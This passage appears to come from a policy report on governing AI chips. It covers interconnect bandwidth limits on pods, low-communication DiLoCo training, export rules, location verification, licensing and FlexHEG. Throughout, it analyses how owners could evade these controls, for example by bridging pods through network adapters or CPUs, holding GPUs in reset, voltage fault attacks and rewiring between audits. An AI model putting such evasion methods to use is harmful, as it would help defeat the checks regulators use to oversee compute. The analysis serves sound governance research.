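For a model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, each pod sends and receives a total of 280 GB per exchange. A 400 Gb/s link, a typical speed inside a data centre, carries that in 5.6 seconds, while a 1 Mb/s link takes about 26 days. If the computing for one step takes 10 seconds, a regulator who wants to slow training a hundredfold needs the exchange to take about 1,000 seconds, which requires limiting the link to about 2.2 Gb/s. These figures count both directions against one limit, so a link that carries its full speed each way at once would halve the times.

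Running a finished model requires much less communication than training one because only text goes in and out. Scher and Thiergart compared the two for Llama 3.1 405B on pods of 128 H100s. Ordinary training needed 131 GB/s in each direction, about 1.5 million times as much as reading users' text, which needed at most about 85 KB/s. A bandwidth limit set between these figures would obstruct training but still allow the finished model to run.

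### Fixed sets

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* credits the fixed set to Kulp and colleagues, who described it in 2024. It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer assembles the chips into a pod and authorises each one to connect only to the others.
2. Each chip keeps a private key in its root of trust and uses it to prove its identity to the rest of the pod.
3. Authorised chips exchange data at full speed, but traffic to anything outside the pod stays below a low limit.
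4. The chips test for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an additional chip, and stop working if they find one.

The US Commerce Department had asked industry about a similar design the year before. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave the example of a set of up to 256 AI chips, with their CPUs and network cards, that could communicate with the outside at no more than 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Products with such a limit might be exempt from export controls. The department asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent, and for estimates of their cost and the demand for them.

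That limit is looser than it sounds. If it applied to outgoing data, a pod training the 70-billion-parameter model would need 140 seconds to send its gradients after each 10-second step. Training would take about 14 times as long, which might not deter a government that had enough chips.

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* also proposes selling chips in fixed sets. It warns that some of the mechanisms it discusses may need years of research before anyone can build them securely, and suggests giving companies time to comply in stages.

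### Adjustable caps and encrypted links

An adjustable cap would replace the fixed list of partners with a limit on how many partners a chip can have. Each chip checks the identity of any chip it communicates with and accepts only as many partners as its cap allows. A regulator can raise or lower the cap with a signed instruction, and chips periodically check for new instructions. This design suits an owner whose permitted activities may change.

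The cap has to apply to the whole connected group. If it limited only the number of partners per chip, an owner could join any number of chips without tampering with them. For example, chips can average gradients by passing them around a ring, where each chip needs only two partners. To enforce a cap on the whole group, each chip would need trustworthy information about chips it never communicates with directly. A fixed set avoids this problem because every member has the same list.

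Encryption could enforce either design. If every chip encrypts all its outgoing traffic, whoever issues the keys decides which chips can read each other's traffic. Blackwell GPUs already have the hardware to encrypt NVLink, but a regulator would need keys that the owner couldn't issue or replace. Without encryption, chips could challenge each other at random intervals, but someone might connect a different device between challenges.

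### A bandwidth switch that inspectors can see

Scher and Thiergart propose a limit for chips that are already in use. Special networking equipment would connect each pod of about 128 GPUs to everything else. A physical switch on this equipment would set the connection to either a normal speed, such as 400 Gb/s, or a very low one, such as 1 Mb/s. Inspectors could confirm the switch's position during random visits, and cameras could watch it between visits. The inspectors wouldn't need to see the owner's code, data or models.

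At 1 Mb/s, loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow the high speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. They also recommend monitoring the supply of approved cables and enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage to block radio signals. Without the cage, a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could carry about 500 Mb/s, enough for some forms of distributed training.

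The owner can easily reverse this arrangement. That makes it easier for a government to accept, since the government could restore its clusters if the agreement ended or if large training runs became safe. But the government could also leave the agreement and soon have full-speed clusters again. A fixed set would be harder to undo because the limit is in the chips.

### Interconnect speed in export rules

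The United States has already used interconnect speed as a legal threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales of advanced chips to China. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), a chip fell under the rule only if it had both a total input and output bandwidth of at least 600 GB/s and a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

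NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which had nearly the same chips as the A100 and H100 but slower links. In October 2023, the government dropped the bandwidth condition, as the National Law Review reported. A chip with a score of 4,800 then needed a licence regardless of its links, so the A800 and H800 became restricted too. The new rule also covered some less powerful chips that packed a lot of processing into a small area, to stop buyers from combining more of them instead.

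Del Sozzo and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained models on a few thousand H800s and compensated for the H800's reduced interconnect bandwidth by dividing the work among the chips more efficiently. This shows that a developer with good engineers and no better chips will redesign its training method around a limit. But the H800's reduction was modest compared with the limits proposed for pods, so DeepSeek's success doesn't show that a 1 Mb/s limit would fail.

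Policy later moved further away from limiting interconnect. In December 2025, the United States approved sales of the H200 to selected customers in return for 25% of the proceeds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) lists networking in large clusters among the advantages the H200 is generally thought to have over Huawei's chips.

The 2022 threshold applied to each chip as sold, so a buyer couldn't exceed it by moving cables. It also placed no limit on how many chips a buyer could connect.

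### What rewiring could falsify

The proposals for pods make claims about wiring that an owner could falsify. The table lists the part on which each limit depends.

| Limit | Parts that must be honest | Claim that rewiring could make false | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | GPUs, and the network adapters at the edge of the pod | These chips exchange data quickly only with each other | A count of all cables leaving the pod, with a meter on each |
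| Adjustable cap | GPUs, which check identities and store the cap | No more than the permitted number of chips work together | Signed lists of partners from every chip, combined into one map |
| Encrypted links | GPUs and the issuer of the keys | Chips with different keys can't share work | Unexpected traffic at a GPU or adapter that could act as a bridge |
| Routing or speed set on the board | NVSwitches, PCIe switches or retimers | The two groups have no fast path between them | A bandwidth test, signed routing tables or an inspection |
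| Bandwidth switch | The switch, its cables and the cameras | Only 1 Mb/s leaves the pod | Inspectors' own test traffic, a search for other cables, a radio survey |

The first three limits are vulnerable to a bridge. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* points out that a few altered devices could carry averaged gradients between pods that are supposed to be separate, so an owner wouldn't have to compromise every chip. In the 70-billion-parameter example, one adapter with a 400 Gb/s link could do this for a whole pod in 5.6 seconds per exchange, less than the time for one step. A pod of 128 GPUs built from DGX H100 servers has 128 cluster adapters, so an inspector who checked ten at random would have about an 8% chance of picking the altered one.

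PCIe offers another way around limits on NVLink. A GPU can pass data to the CPU, which forwards it to another pod through a network adapter. The GPU cannot detect whether the CPU will store the data or send it on. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests adding delay to the PCIe connection as a deterrent, but the delay would do little to slow training methods that exchange updates in the background.

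A retimer is poorly suited to enforcing a strict bandwidth limit. Even the slowest standard PCIe link it could impose, a single first-generation lane, carries about 2 Gb/s. An owner could also restore full speed by reconfiguring or replacing the retimer, though the negotiated speed at the two ports would reveal the change.

### Enforcement in the GPU or on the board

An interconnect limit built into the GPU still applies when someone moves the chip to another server. Even if the owner replaces a cable, a retimer or a whole switch, a GPU that encrypts its traffic will exchange usable data only with partners that have the right keys. The unattested parts along an NVLink path then matter much less, which is a strong reason to put the identity check in the GPU.

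The GPU is a worse place to measure what leaves the pod. In the US government's example, GPUs and CPUs inside the pod can communicate quickly, so the 1 GB/s limit has to apply at the network cards, where traffic leaves. One alternative is to give each of the 256 GPUs an equal share of the limit, about 4 MB/s, and count everything it sends over PCIe. This would not require trusting the network cards, but it would slow ordinary work inside the pod, such as saving a model to disk.

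Enforcement on the board or in the network can work with existing GPUs, and an inspector can see some of it, but an owner can bypass it with a cable. Each adapter or switch detects only the devices directly connected to it, so it cannot determine the size of the whole cluster. NVIDIA's management software monitors the whole cluster, but the owner runs it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* doubts that one management system could enforce limits on all clusters, because they differ in layout and suppliers.

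The two approaches work best together. GPUs can check which chips may join a pod, and a metered connection that the inspector controls can limit what leaves it. A search for unmetered exits would still be necessary.

### Training methods that communicate rarely

All these designs assume that large training runs need a lot of communication, and a family of methods called DiLoCo weakens that assumption. In ordinary data-parallel training, pods average their gradients after every step. DiLoCo lets them work alone for longer:

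1. Every pod starts with the same parameters.
2. Each pod trains on its own data for H steps without contacting the others.
3. Each pod reports how far its parameters have moved.
4. A server averages these changes and uses the result to update the shared parameters.
5. The pods receive the new parameters and start again.

The server treats the average change as if it were a gradient:

shared update = average over pods of (old parameters − pod's new parameters)

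The pods exchange data once every H steps, so average traffic falls by a factor of H. In the original experiment, pods worked alone for 500 steps between exchanges and produced a model about as good as one from ordinary training, but the model had only 150 million parameters. A follow-up with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than ordinary training at 125 steps and worse still at 500. Developers can also compress the updates. Scher and Thiergart estimated that the two techniques could each cut traffic by a factor of about 100, or 10,000 together, though they warn that multiplying the savings is imprecise.

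Later results strengthened the objection. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step, in the background. With the work divided among eight groups of chips, it matched ordinary training for models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. The 5-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens (units of text or image data), averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training, and needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the method also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, a range that includes the 2.2 Gb/s limit calculated above.

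The next table applies these methods to the 70-billion-parameter model. It assumes that a step still takes 10 seconds and that pods exchange data while they compute.

| Limit on the pod | Averaging every step | One of 24 fragments per step | 10,000 times less traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s, outgoing data only | 14 times slower | No slowdown | No slowdown |
| 2.2 Gb/s, both directions together | 100 times slower | 4 times slower | No slowdown |
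| 1 Mb/s, both directions together | 220,000 times slower | 9,300 times slower | 22 times slower |

On these assumptions, the example limit that the US government published in 2023 would no longer slow training. The owner wouldn't need to alter a chip or move a cable. Every signature would be valid and every statement about the wiring would be true, but the regulator would be wrong to conclude that the pods couldn't train a model together.

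Other features of Google's system would also help such an owner. The groups of chips normally exchange updates through a central program that runs on ordinary CPUs, so a GPU that checks the identity of the GPUs it communicates with might never connect directly to one from another pod. The groups can also contain different generations of chips, and new groups can join partway through. In one test, Douillard and colleagues quadrupled the number of groups for half of the computation, and the run finished in 62% of the usual time. An owner could do something similar with separate pods that are idle at night.

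Low-communication training also makes minor routes out of a server more important. With 10,000 times less traffic, the 70-billion-parameter model needs only about 22 Mb/s per pod to train at full speed. An inspector looking for a hidden 400 Gb/s connection can concentrate on a few kinds of cable, but one looking for a 22 Mb/s connection also has to check the BMC's network port, since host software can pass data to the BMC. Whether that internal channel is fast enough depends on the server.

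### Replies to the objection

Scher and Thiergart anticipated these methods when they chose the 1 Mb/s limit. They assumed that training Llama with 10,000 times less traffic would need about 13 MB/s in each direction, and set the limit about 100 times lower. The same limit slows a smaller model less, as the table shows, but a 22-fold slowdown would still stretch a three-month run to more than five years.

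The limit can't be lowered much further, because reading users' text at full speed takes up to 85 KB/s and the 1 Mb/s limit allows 125 KB/s. With the 10,000-fold saving, training needs about 150 times as much bandwidth as running the model, down from 1.5 million times. If new methods cut training's needs by another factor of 150, no limit could slow training without also slowing the running of the model. Compressing the text could widen the gap again, but models that process images or video may need more bandwidth than this estimate assumes.

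Separate limits for incoming and outgoing data would help. A pod receives text much faster than it generates it, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that generated text needs only about 17 KB/s. If outgoing data were limited to that rate, sending training updates would take about seven times as long as under the 125 KB/s limit. The occasional high-speed periods could also apply only to incoming data, since an owner needs them to load models. If they applied in both directions, pods could exchange complete updates every 48 hours. At 10 seconds per step, pods would run more than 17,000 training steps between exchanges, compared with 500 in the original DiLoCo experiment, so model quality would probably suffer.

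Dividing the model itself among pods wouldn't easily defeat the limit either. In pipeline parallelism, each pod holds some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next pod. Scher and Thiergart calculated that 128 pods joined by 1 Mb/s links could process 12.5 tokens per second this way, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. Llama's developers processed about 2.6 million tokens per second.

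A regulator could also require smaller pods. In DiLoCo, every group of chips needs a complete copy of the model. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, which can't hold Llama 3.1 405B at 2 bytes per parameter, let alone the extra data needed to train it. But a pod that small also couldn't run the model for customers, and larger pods run models more efficiently.

The lack of a published DiLoCo run at the scale of the most advanced models is another possible reply, but it would be a weak basis for a long-term treaty. The largest model in these studies had 12 billion parameters, and a result at that size doesn't settle what happens at several hundred billion. However, Douillard and colleagues found that their method compared better with ordinary training as models grew.

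Regulators can also count chips wherever they are, so splitting a cluster doesn't take it outside the rules. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) simulates training across many small sites under a proposed agreement that would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be registered. It also describes registration requirements that would make evasion much harder and detection easier. The system would then depend mainly on knowing where the chips are, and bandwidth limits would add delay.

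### Replacing failed chips

Chips and network equipment fail regularly in large clusters, and there is no obvious way to add a replacement to a fixed set of chips. Douillard and colleagues assumed in their simulations that each chip is interrupted once a year, a deliberately harsh figure. At that rate, a set of 256 would have about five interruptions a week. Most wouldn't require a new chip, but if one in ten did, the owner would need a replacement about every two weeks.

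If failed chips can't be replaced, the set shrinks until the owner has to discard the working chips too. But if replacement is too easy, an owner can use it to enlarge the set. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* leaves open how to update the list securely. The regulator could sign a new list that replaces one chip with another, and every remaining chip would then reject the old list. The manufacturer could also include a few spares from the start and let the chips activate a spare only after removing another chip.

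An adjustable cap makes it simpler to replace a chip because no one has to rewrite a list. With the bandwidth switch, a technician can swap GPUs freely as long as the pod's size and external cables stay the same.

In each case, the regulator also has to know what happened to the old chip. An owner could report a working GPU as failed, receive a replacement and use the old one elsewhere. Removing the old GPU's key from the list would keep it out of the original set, but it might still work in a server that doesn't check lists. The regulator would have to collect failed chips or watch the owner destroy them.

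## Which components each chip governance scheme must trust

Some schemes for governing AI chips limit interconnect. Others check a chip's location, count an owner's chips, stop a chip that lacks a valid licence, or record what a chip computes. A compromised component might be able to falsify such a scheme's report, only block it, or not affect it at all. Finding out which requires tracing the evidence from the point of measurement to the verifier.

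### Location verification

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers delay-based verification, a form of distance bounding over the internet, the most promising approach. Servers at known places, called landmarks, send challenges to a chip and time its signed replies. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and that NVIDIA would need only a firmware update to take part.

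The reply passes from the GPU through the host's software and a network adapter, then crosses the internet to the landmark. Anything along the way can delay it, but a delay only makes the chip look farther away. However, reply times vary even without tampering, so the verifier has to accept some slow replies, and each extra millisecond it allows could hide a relay of about 100 km.

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes shrinking the timing allowance by putting a 5G radio, the keys and an enforcement circuit inside the GPU package. In the paper's simulation, low-latency 5G cut the spread in honest reply times to 2.60 milliseconds, which could hide a relay of about 260 km. The verifier rejected every reply relayed from 300 km away. With ordinary 5G, it rejected every relayed reply only once the relay reached 2,000 km.

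NVIDIA's product, Fleet Intelligence, is less ambitious. According to NVIDIA, a program on the host collects data about the GPUs and sends their signed measurements to NVIDIA's attestation service, daily or on demand. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, says the system estimates location from the delay between the GPU and NVIDIA's servers, about as accurately as an internet address would. NVIDIA's description doesn't specify whether the GPU signs each timed reply. If the host program answers instead, an owner could run that program in a permitted country and have it fetch signed measurements from a GPU elsewhere. Rajaraman and colleagues also point out that the operator can disable or remove the program.

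NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional service. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the software, which it said already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no start date, list of chips or penalty for refusing. Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, so its inventory entry for an H100 is unsigned.

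Even a perfect system of this kind couldn't show who is using a chip remotely. Timing is accurate to about 20 miles at best, too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart, according to an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported by Voltgrid News. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could also have another machine answer from the expected location. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel suggest recognising the hardware by its physical quirks instead of a key. They re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

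### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some check against diversion. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or physical. Periodic on-site audits would count, so the department could carry out the act without any change to the chips.

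As of 4 December 2026, the act was not law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, and expected to release the text within days. Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, and Politico called his support significant, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). One of the other two bills would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

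### Chip registration and counting

A register lists each chip with its owner and site, and counting the chips tests whether the register is accurate. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and distributed training could let many small sites train a model together.

Signed answers can support the claim that the listed GPUs exist, but not the claim that there are no others, so the table below treats the two claims separately.

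US law so far requires few records of which chips are at a site. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that export filings record cumulative shipments, not what is at a site today, and that the general record-keeping rules don't cover inventory logs. Only Data Center Validated End Users, a special category under the export rules, must keep such logs and report twice a year. The paper also proposes asking owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips. This would be a good test of whether an owner still has the listed chips, but it would not find unlisted ones.

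### Licences that expire

Under offline licensing, a chip runs only while it holds a valid licence. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes the licence as a signed authorisation with a budget and an expiry date, which the chip can check without contacting anyone. The host or the BMC can deliver the licence, but neither can forge or extend one.

The chip must be able to detect when the licence has expired. If it takes the time from the host, the owner can set the clock back and keep using an expired licence. A licence for a fixed number of operations needs no clock, but the chip then needs a counter that keeps its value when the power is cut. Otherwise, each restart would restore the full allowance.

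*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through the chip, so that disabling a few would not unlock the rest. Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a firmware version might work on existing chips. They warn that an attacker could get a chip to accept altered firmware by disturbing its voltage as it checks the firmware's signature.

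No NVIDIA GPU enforces such a licence today. NVIDIA says its GPUs have no kill switches, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists hardware-enforced licensing among the mechanisms that still need research. Congress has also moved away from the idea. Representative Bill Foster planned a bill that would stop unlicensed chips from booting, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act instead deferred the more invasive enforcement mechanisms until after a feasibility study, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

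### Metering and attestation of workloads

A meter in the chip would count operations and sign the total. Workload attestation gives evidence of which program ran, and perhaps on what data. Petrie and Aarne name two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are using the processor's trusted execution environment to build such records of AI training.

The signed evidence comes from both the CPU and the GPU. The CPU's part is weaker because researchers have extracted signing keys from Intel processors with cheap equipment. On Hopper servers in Protected PCIe mode, the scheme must also trust the NVSwitches that link the GPUs. Data crosses them unencrypted, so a compromised switch could change the computation without changing the signed description of the program.

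Scher and Thiergart describe using these records for compute accounting. A data centre logs what each chip did, a verifier re-runs some of the work, and the owner shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. An undeclared GPU would defeat this argument because its hours would not be counted.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists on-chip metering and workload attestation as needing research. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it relied on the developers' own figures. Fleet Intelligence reports how busy GPUs are, but it relies on the program on the host, which the owner controls.

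### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, combines a Guarantee Processor, which monitors a chip's work and checks it against rules, with a Secure Enclosure, which protects the chip and the processor from tampering. A developer could use a FlexHEG to prove that it had kept to a limit without showing anyone its model. The rules can change later if enough of the agreed parties approve.

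The trust a FlexHEG needs depends on where the Guarantee Processor goes. Petrie and Aarne consider these places:

- **Inside the GPU.** This gives the best security and access to data, but needs the chip maker's help and years of preparation.
- **In a spare PCIe slot.** The processor could read the GPU's memory from there, but a skilled attacker might fake the readings, because they pass through other parts on the way.
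- **In place of the network adapter.** The processor would sit on the GPU's data path and could check what passes without having to trust the GPU's internals.
- **In place of the BMC.** This part is easy to swap, but as the recorded attacks on BMCs suggest, its replacement would need much stronger security.

FlexHEG is still a design. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large data centres by 2027, but they estimated that an integrated version would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace ordinary chips in frontier development. Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one retrofitted version in under two years.

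### The schemes against the components

The table shows the most each component could do if it were compromised and everything else worked as intended. It rests on three assumptions: the scheme treats a missing report as a failure, the GPU withstands disturbances to its voltage, and whoever controls the BMC can take over the host, as NVIDIA's team did with AMI's firmware.

| Scheme and claim | GPU package | CPU and host software | BMC | Power, reset and presence parts | PCIe switches, retimers | NVSwitches | Network adapters |
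|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, if the GPU signs each timed reply | Falsify | Block | Block | Block | Block | Irrelevant | Block |
| Location, if a host program replies | Falsify | Falsify | Falsify | Block | Block | Irrelevant | Block |
| Register: at least these GPUs exist | Falsify | Block | Block | Block | Block | Irrelevant | Block |
| Count: there are no other GPUs | Falsify | Falsify | Falsify | Falsify | Falsify | Falsify | Falsify |
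| Licence, with the clock or counter in the GPU | Falsify | Block | Block | Block | Block | Irrelevant | Block |
| Metering inside the GPU | Falsify | Block | Block | Block | Block | Irrelevant | Block |
| Workload attestation across several GPUs | Falsify | Falsify | Block | Block | Block | Falsify on Hopper, block on Blackwell | Block |
| FlexHEG inside the GPU | Falsify | Block | Block | Block | Block | Irrelevant | Block |
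| FlexHEG in the network adapter | Block | Falsify | Falsify | Block | Falsify | Falsify | Falsify |

The row for counting differs from the others because blocking a GPU's response also falsifies the count. If a CPLD holds a ninth GPU in reset, that GPU can't answer, and the verifier wrongly counts eight.

In the last row, the adapter is supposed to observe all traffic entering or leaving the GPU. Any part that gives the GPU another route can therefore make the adapter's report false. An NVSwitch provides such a route in normal operation, so this version would need some way to close or monitor NVLink.

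Every scheme also depends on people and equipment outside the server. Even if no component inside the server is compromised, a scheme could fail if a manufacturer certifies a false key, a landmark isn't where the verifier thinks it is, or someone steals the licence-signing key.

### The argument for a small trusted base

Most rows of the table have one "Falsify", in the column for the GPU. This pattern is the basis of an argument for ignoring most of the server:

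1. The GPU package holds the signing key, so nothing on the board can forge its statements.
2. It also holds the clock or counter, so nothing on the board can mislead it about when a licence ends.
3. It stops itself when the licence runs out, so nothing on the board can keep it running.
4. The board can then only lose or delay messages, which eventually stops the owner's own GPU.

If this is right, a regulator doesn't need to attest retimers, CPLDs or even the BMC. Rajaraman and colleagues make a strong version of the argument, because their radio inside the package removes the host software, the PCIe links and the BMC from the verification path.

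The first premise holds only if the GPU package can withstand interference from the hardware around it. The board supplies the GPU's power, and the PMFault experiments showed that a change in voltage can make an Intel CPU leak a protected program's key. A GPU would have to monitor its supply voltage and shut down when the voltage goes out of range. That seems achievable, but an attestation report won't show whether the chip does this.

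The third premise is false for GPUs on sale now. They run by default, so an owner who blocks a report loses nothing unless a regulator follows up. Removing Fleet Intelligence may break NVIDIA's terms, but NVIDIA describes the program as read-only, so it cannot stop the GPU from running.

A GPU that stops by default can also stop working for an honest owner. Rajaraman and colleagues set their time limit so that one honest reply in a thousand fails. An earlier scheme erased the chip's key after a failure, which at that rate would eventually disable every honest chip. Rajaraman and colleagues use short leases instead. A GPU that fails a check pauses when its current lease ends and resumes after it next passes a check. The verifier flags a possible relay only after nine failures in a thousand checks, which an honest GPU would reach in about one in a million sets of a thousand checks.

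### Claims about things outside the GPU

The argument works for claims about a single GPU, such as whether it has a licence or how many operations it has done. Claims about composition concern other devices, and a GPU can't report a device it doesn't communicate with.

Licences do help with counting GPUs. If no GPU can work without one, the regulator can count the licences it has signed to find the maximum number of working GPUs, without inspecting any servers. A ninth GPU hidden in a server without a licence would be useless to its owner. Licensing is the best solution to the problem of the silent GPU, and it doesn't depend on the board.

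The licensing scheme has two gaps. First, older GPUs and those from makers outside the scheme run without licences. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of chips stays useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch, so older chips would leave a gap for years even if every new chip had the mechanism. Second, the licences don't show how GPUs are connected. A hundred licensed GPUs could work as one cluster or as ten separate ones under the same licences. Lists of permitted partners, as in fixed sets, would narrow this gap, but a bridge through a CPU or a network adapter would still get around them.

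A small trusted base is enough for rules about whether and how much a chip may compute. But the unattested components still matter for rules about how many chips there are or how they connect, at least until unlicensed chips are too old to be useful.

### Sealing, attesting or inspecting the rest of the server

One response is to extend the secure enclosure from the GPU to the whole server. According to Petrie and Aarne, an enclosure that shows evidence of tampering is enough to verify past behaviour, but a promise about future behaviour requires one that permanently disables the chip if someone tampers with it. A sealed DGX H100 would keep the parts it had when it was sealed, and an inspector would only have to check the cables that come out.

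The seal wouldn't block network traffic, though, so an operator could still update the retimers and CPLDs through the BMC's network port. The enclosure would need to block such updates or come with attestation of the parts inside. The owner also couldn't replace a failed part without breaking the seal. Petrie and Aarne accept either regular maintenance or a design that tolerates some failures. Power supplies could perhaps stay outside the seal, but drives are riskier because their PCIe slots could hold other devices. For example, Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging a Guarantee Processor into one of the drive slots of an NVL72 tray.

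Making every component attest would expose altered firmware in the parts that now lack a signature. If the reports also covered each part's settings and neighbours, they would help most with claims about wiring. This approach can't expose a part that sends no report, and it would increase false alarms. If each of the 37 parts with firmware in a DGX H100 produced a false mismatch once in a thousand checks, about 3.6% of honest servers would fail each round. Parts without a root of trust would also need new hardware.

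Physical inspection needs no new chips. Scher and Thiergart say that governments could start at once if they agreed to admit inspectors, and that access of this kind can often replace technology that isn't ready. It is also the most direct way to find a GPU that someone has switched off. Avellar and Grunewald rate the options for checking location as follows:

| Method | Effectiveness | Access it requires |
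|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive |
| Random requests to return chips | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location | High | Not invasive |
| Remote video, or a walkthrough that an auditor directs | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Export documents | Low | Not invasive |

These ratings are for catching diverted chips, not for checking what is inside a server. Avellar and Grunewald suggest running delay-based checks continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. They warn that owners could fake video with AI. Because the Supermicro-linked case involved replica servers, they also want inspectors to check that equipment runs. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act asks only for "periodic" audits, which would let an owner move equipment before a visit. This objection is serious for checking a server's composition, since an owner could disconnect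 a cable or remove a GPU in minutes.

Inspection and a small trusted base complement each other. Inspectors can establish what a server contains and how it is wired on the day they visit, and the GPUs can report their own state between visits. Neither covers rewiring between visits, so seals or attestation of the switches would add the most there.

### Cost and privacy

The cheapest schemes use what chips already have. NVIDIA offers Fleet Intelligence free of charge, and delay-based location needs landmarks and firmware. Rajaraman and colleagues' version needs a new GPU package and, at each site, a private 5G cell run by a licensed carrier. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers might accept FlexHEG adding 1 to 2% to their costs ordinarily, 5% if regulations demanded it, and 20% with strong top-level support. These figures are limits on what developers would tolerate, not estimates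 of what FlexHEG would cost. Inspections mainly require staff time. The administration requested $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security for 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald say would not fully close its resource gap.

The schemes rank differently on privacy than on cost. A delay measurement can reveal little more than the region a chip is in, and FlexHEG could report only whether an owner had followed a rule. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including power use, errors and how busy each GPU is, and sends it to NVIDIA, which sold the chips. NVIDIA publishes the program's source code so customers can check what it collects. An inspector inside a data centre might learn the layout and size of a cluster, which a company or government may consider secret.

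### The industry's objection to built-in controls

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, wrote in March 2026 that the act's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could implement the measures. NVIDIA did not confirm this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says that prototypes already run on H100s and that requiring proof at global scale before any deployment makes that proof impossible to get.

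The industry's argument that these mechanisms aren't feasible looks weak for location verification, especially now that NVIDIA is about to require its own tool abroad. The argument is much stronger for enforcement. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that enforcement mechanisms remain mostly policy proposals, without designs that engineers could build. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that a flaw in its security blocks could stop legitimate work.

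Licensing also raises an objection of principle that better engineering would not remove. A GPU that needs a licence to run depends on whoever holds the signing key, so a thief, or a government in a dispute, could halt data centres in many countries by withholding renewals. More depends on that one key as the trusted base gets smaller. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each licence. This makes theft and abuse harder, but it also lets a few parties stop the chips by refusing to sign.

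The Chip Security Act avoids most of this dispute. CSIS reports that the 2025 draft did not require a kill switch and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. A compliant chip can therefore keep running in the wrong place even after it or an auditor reports its location.
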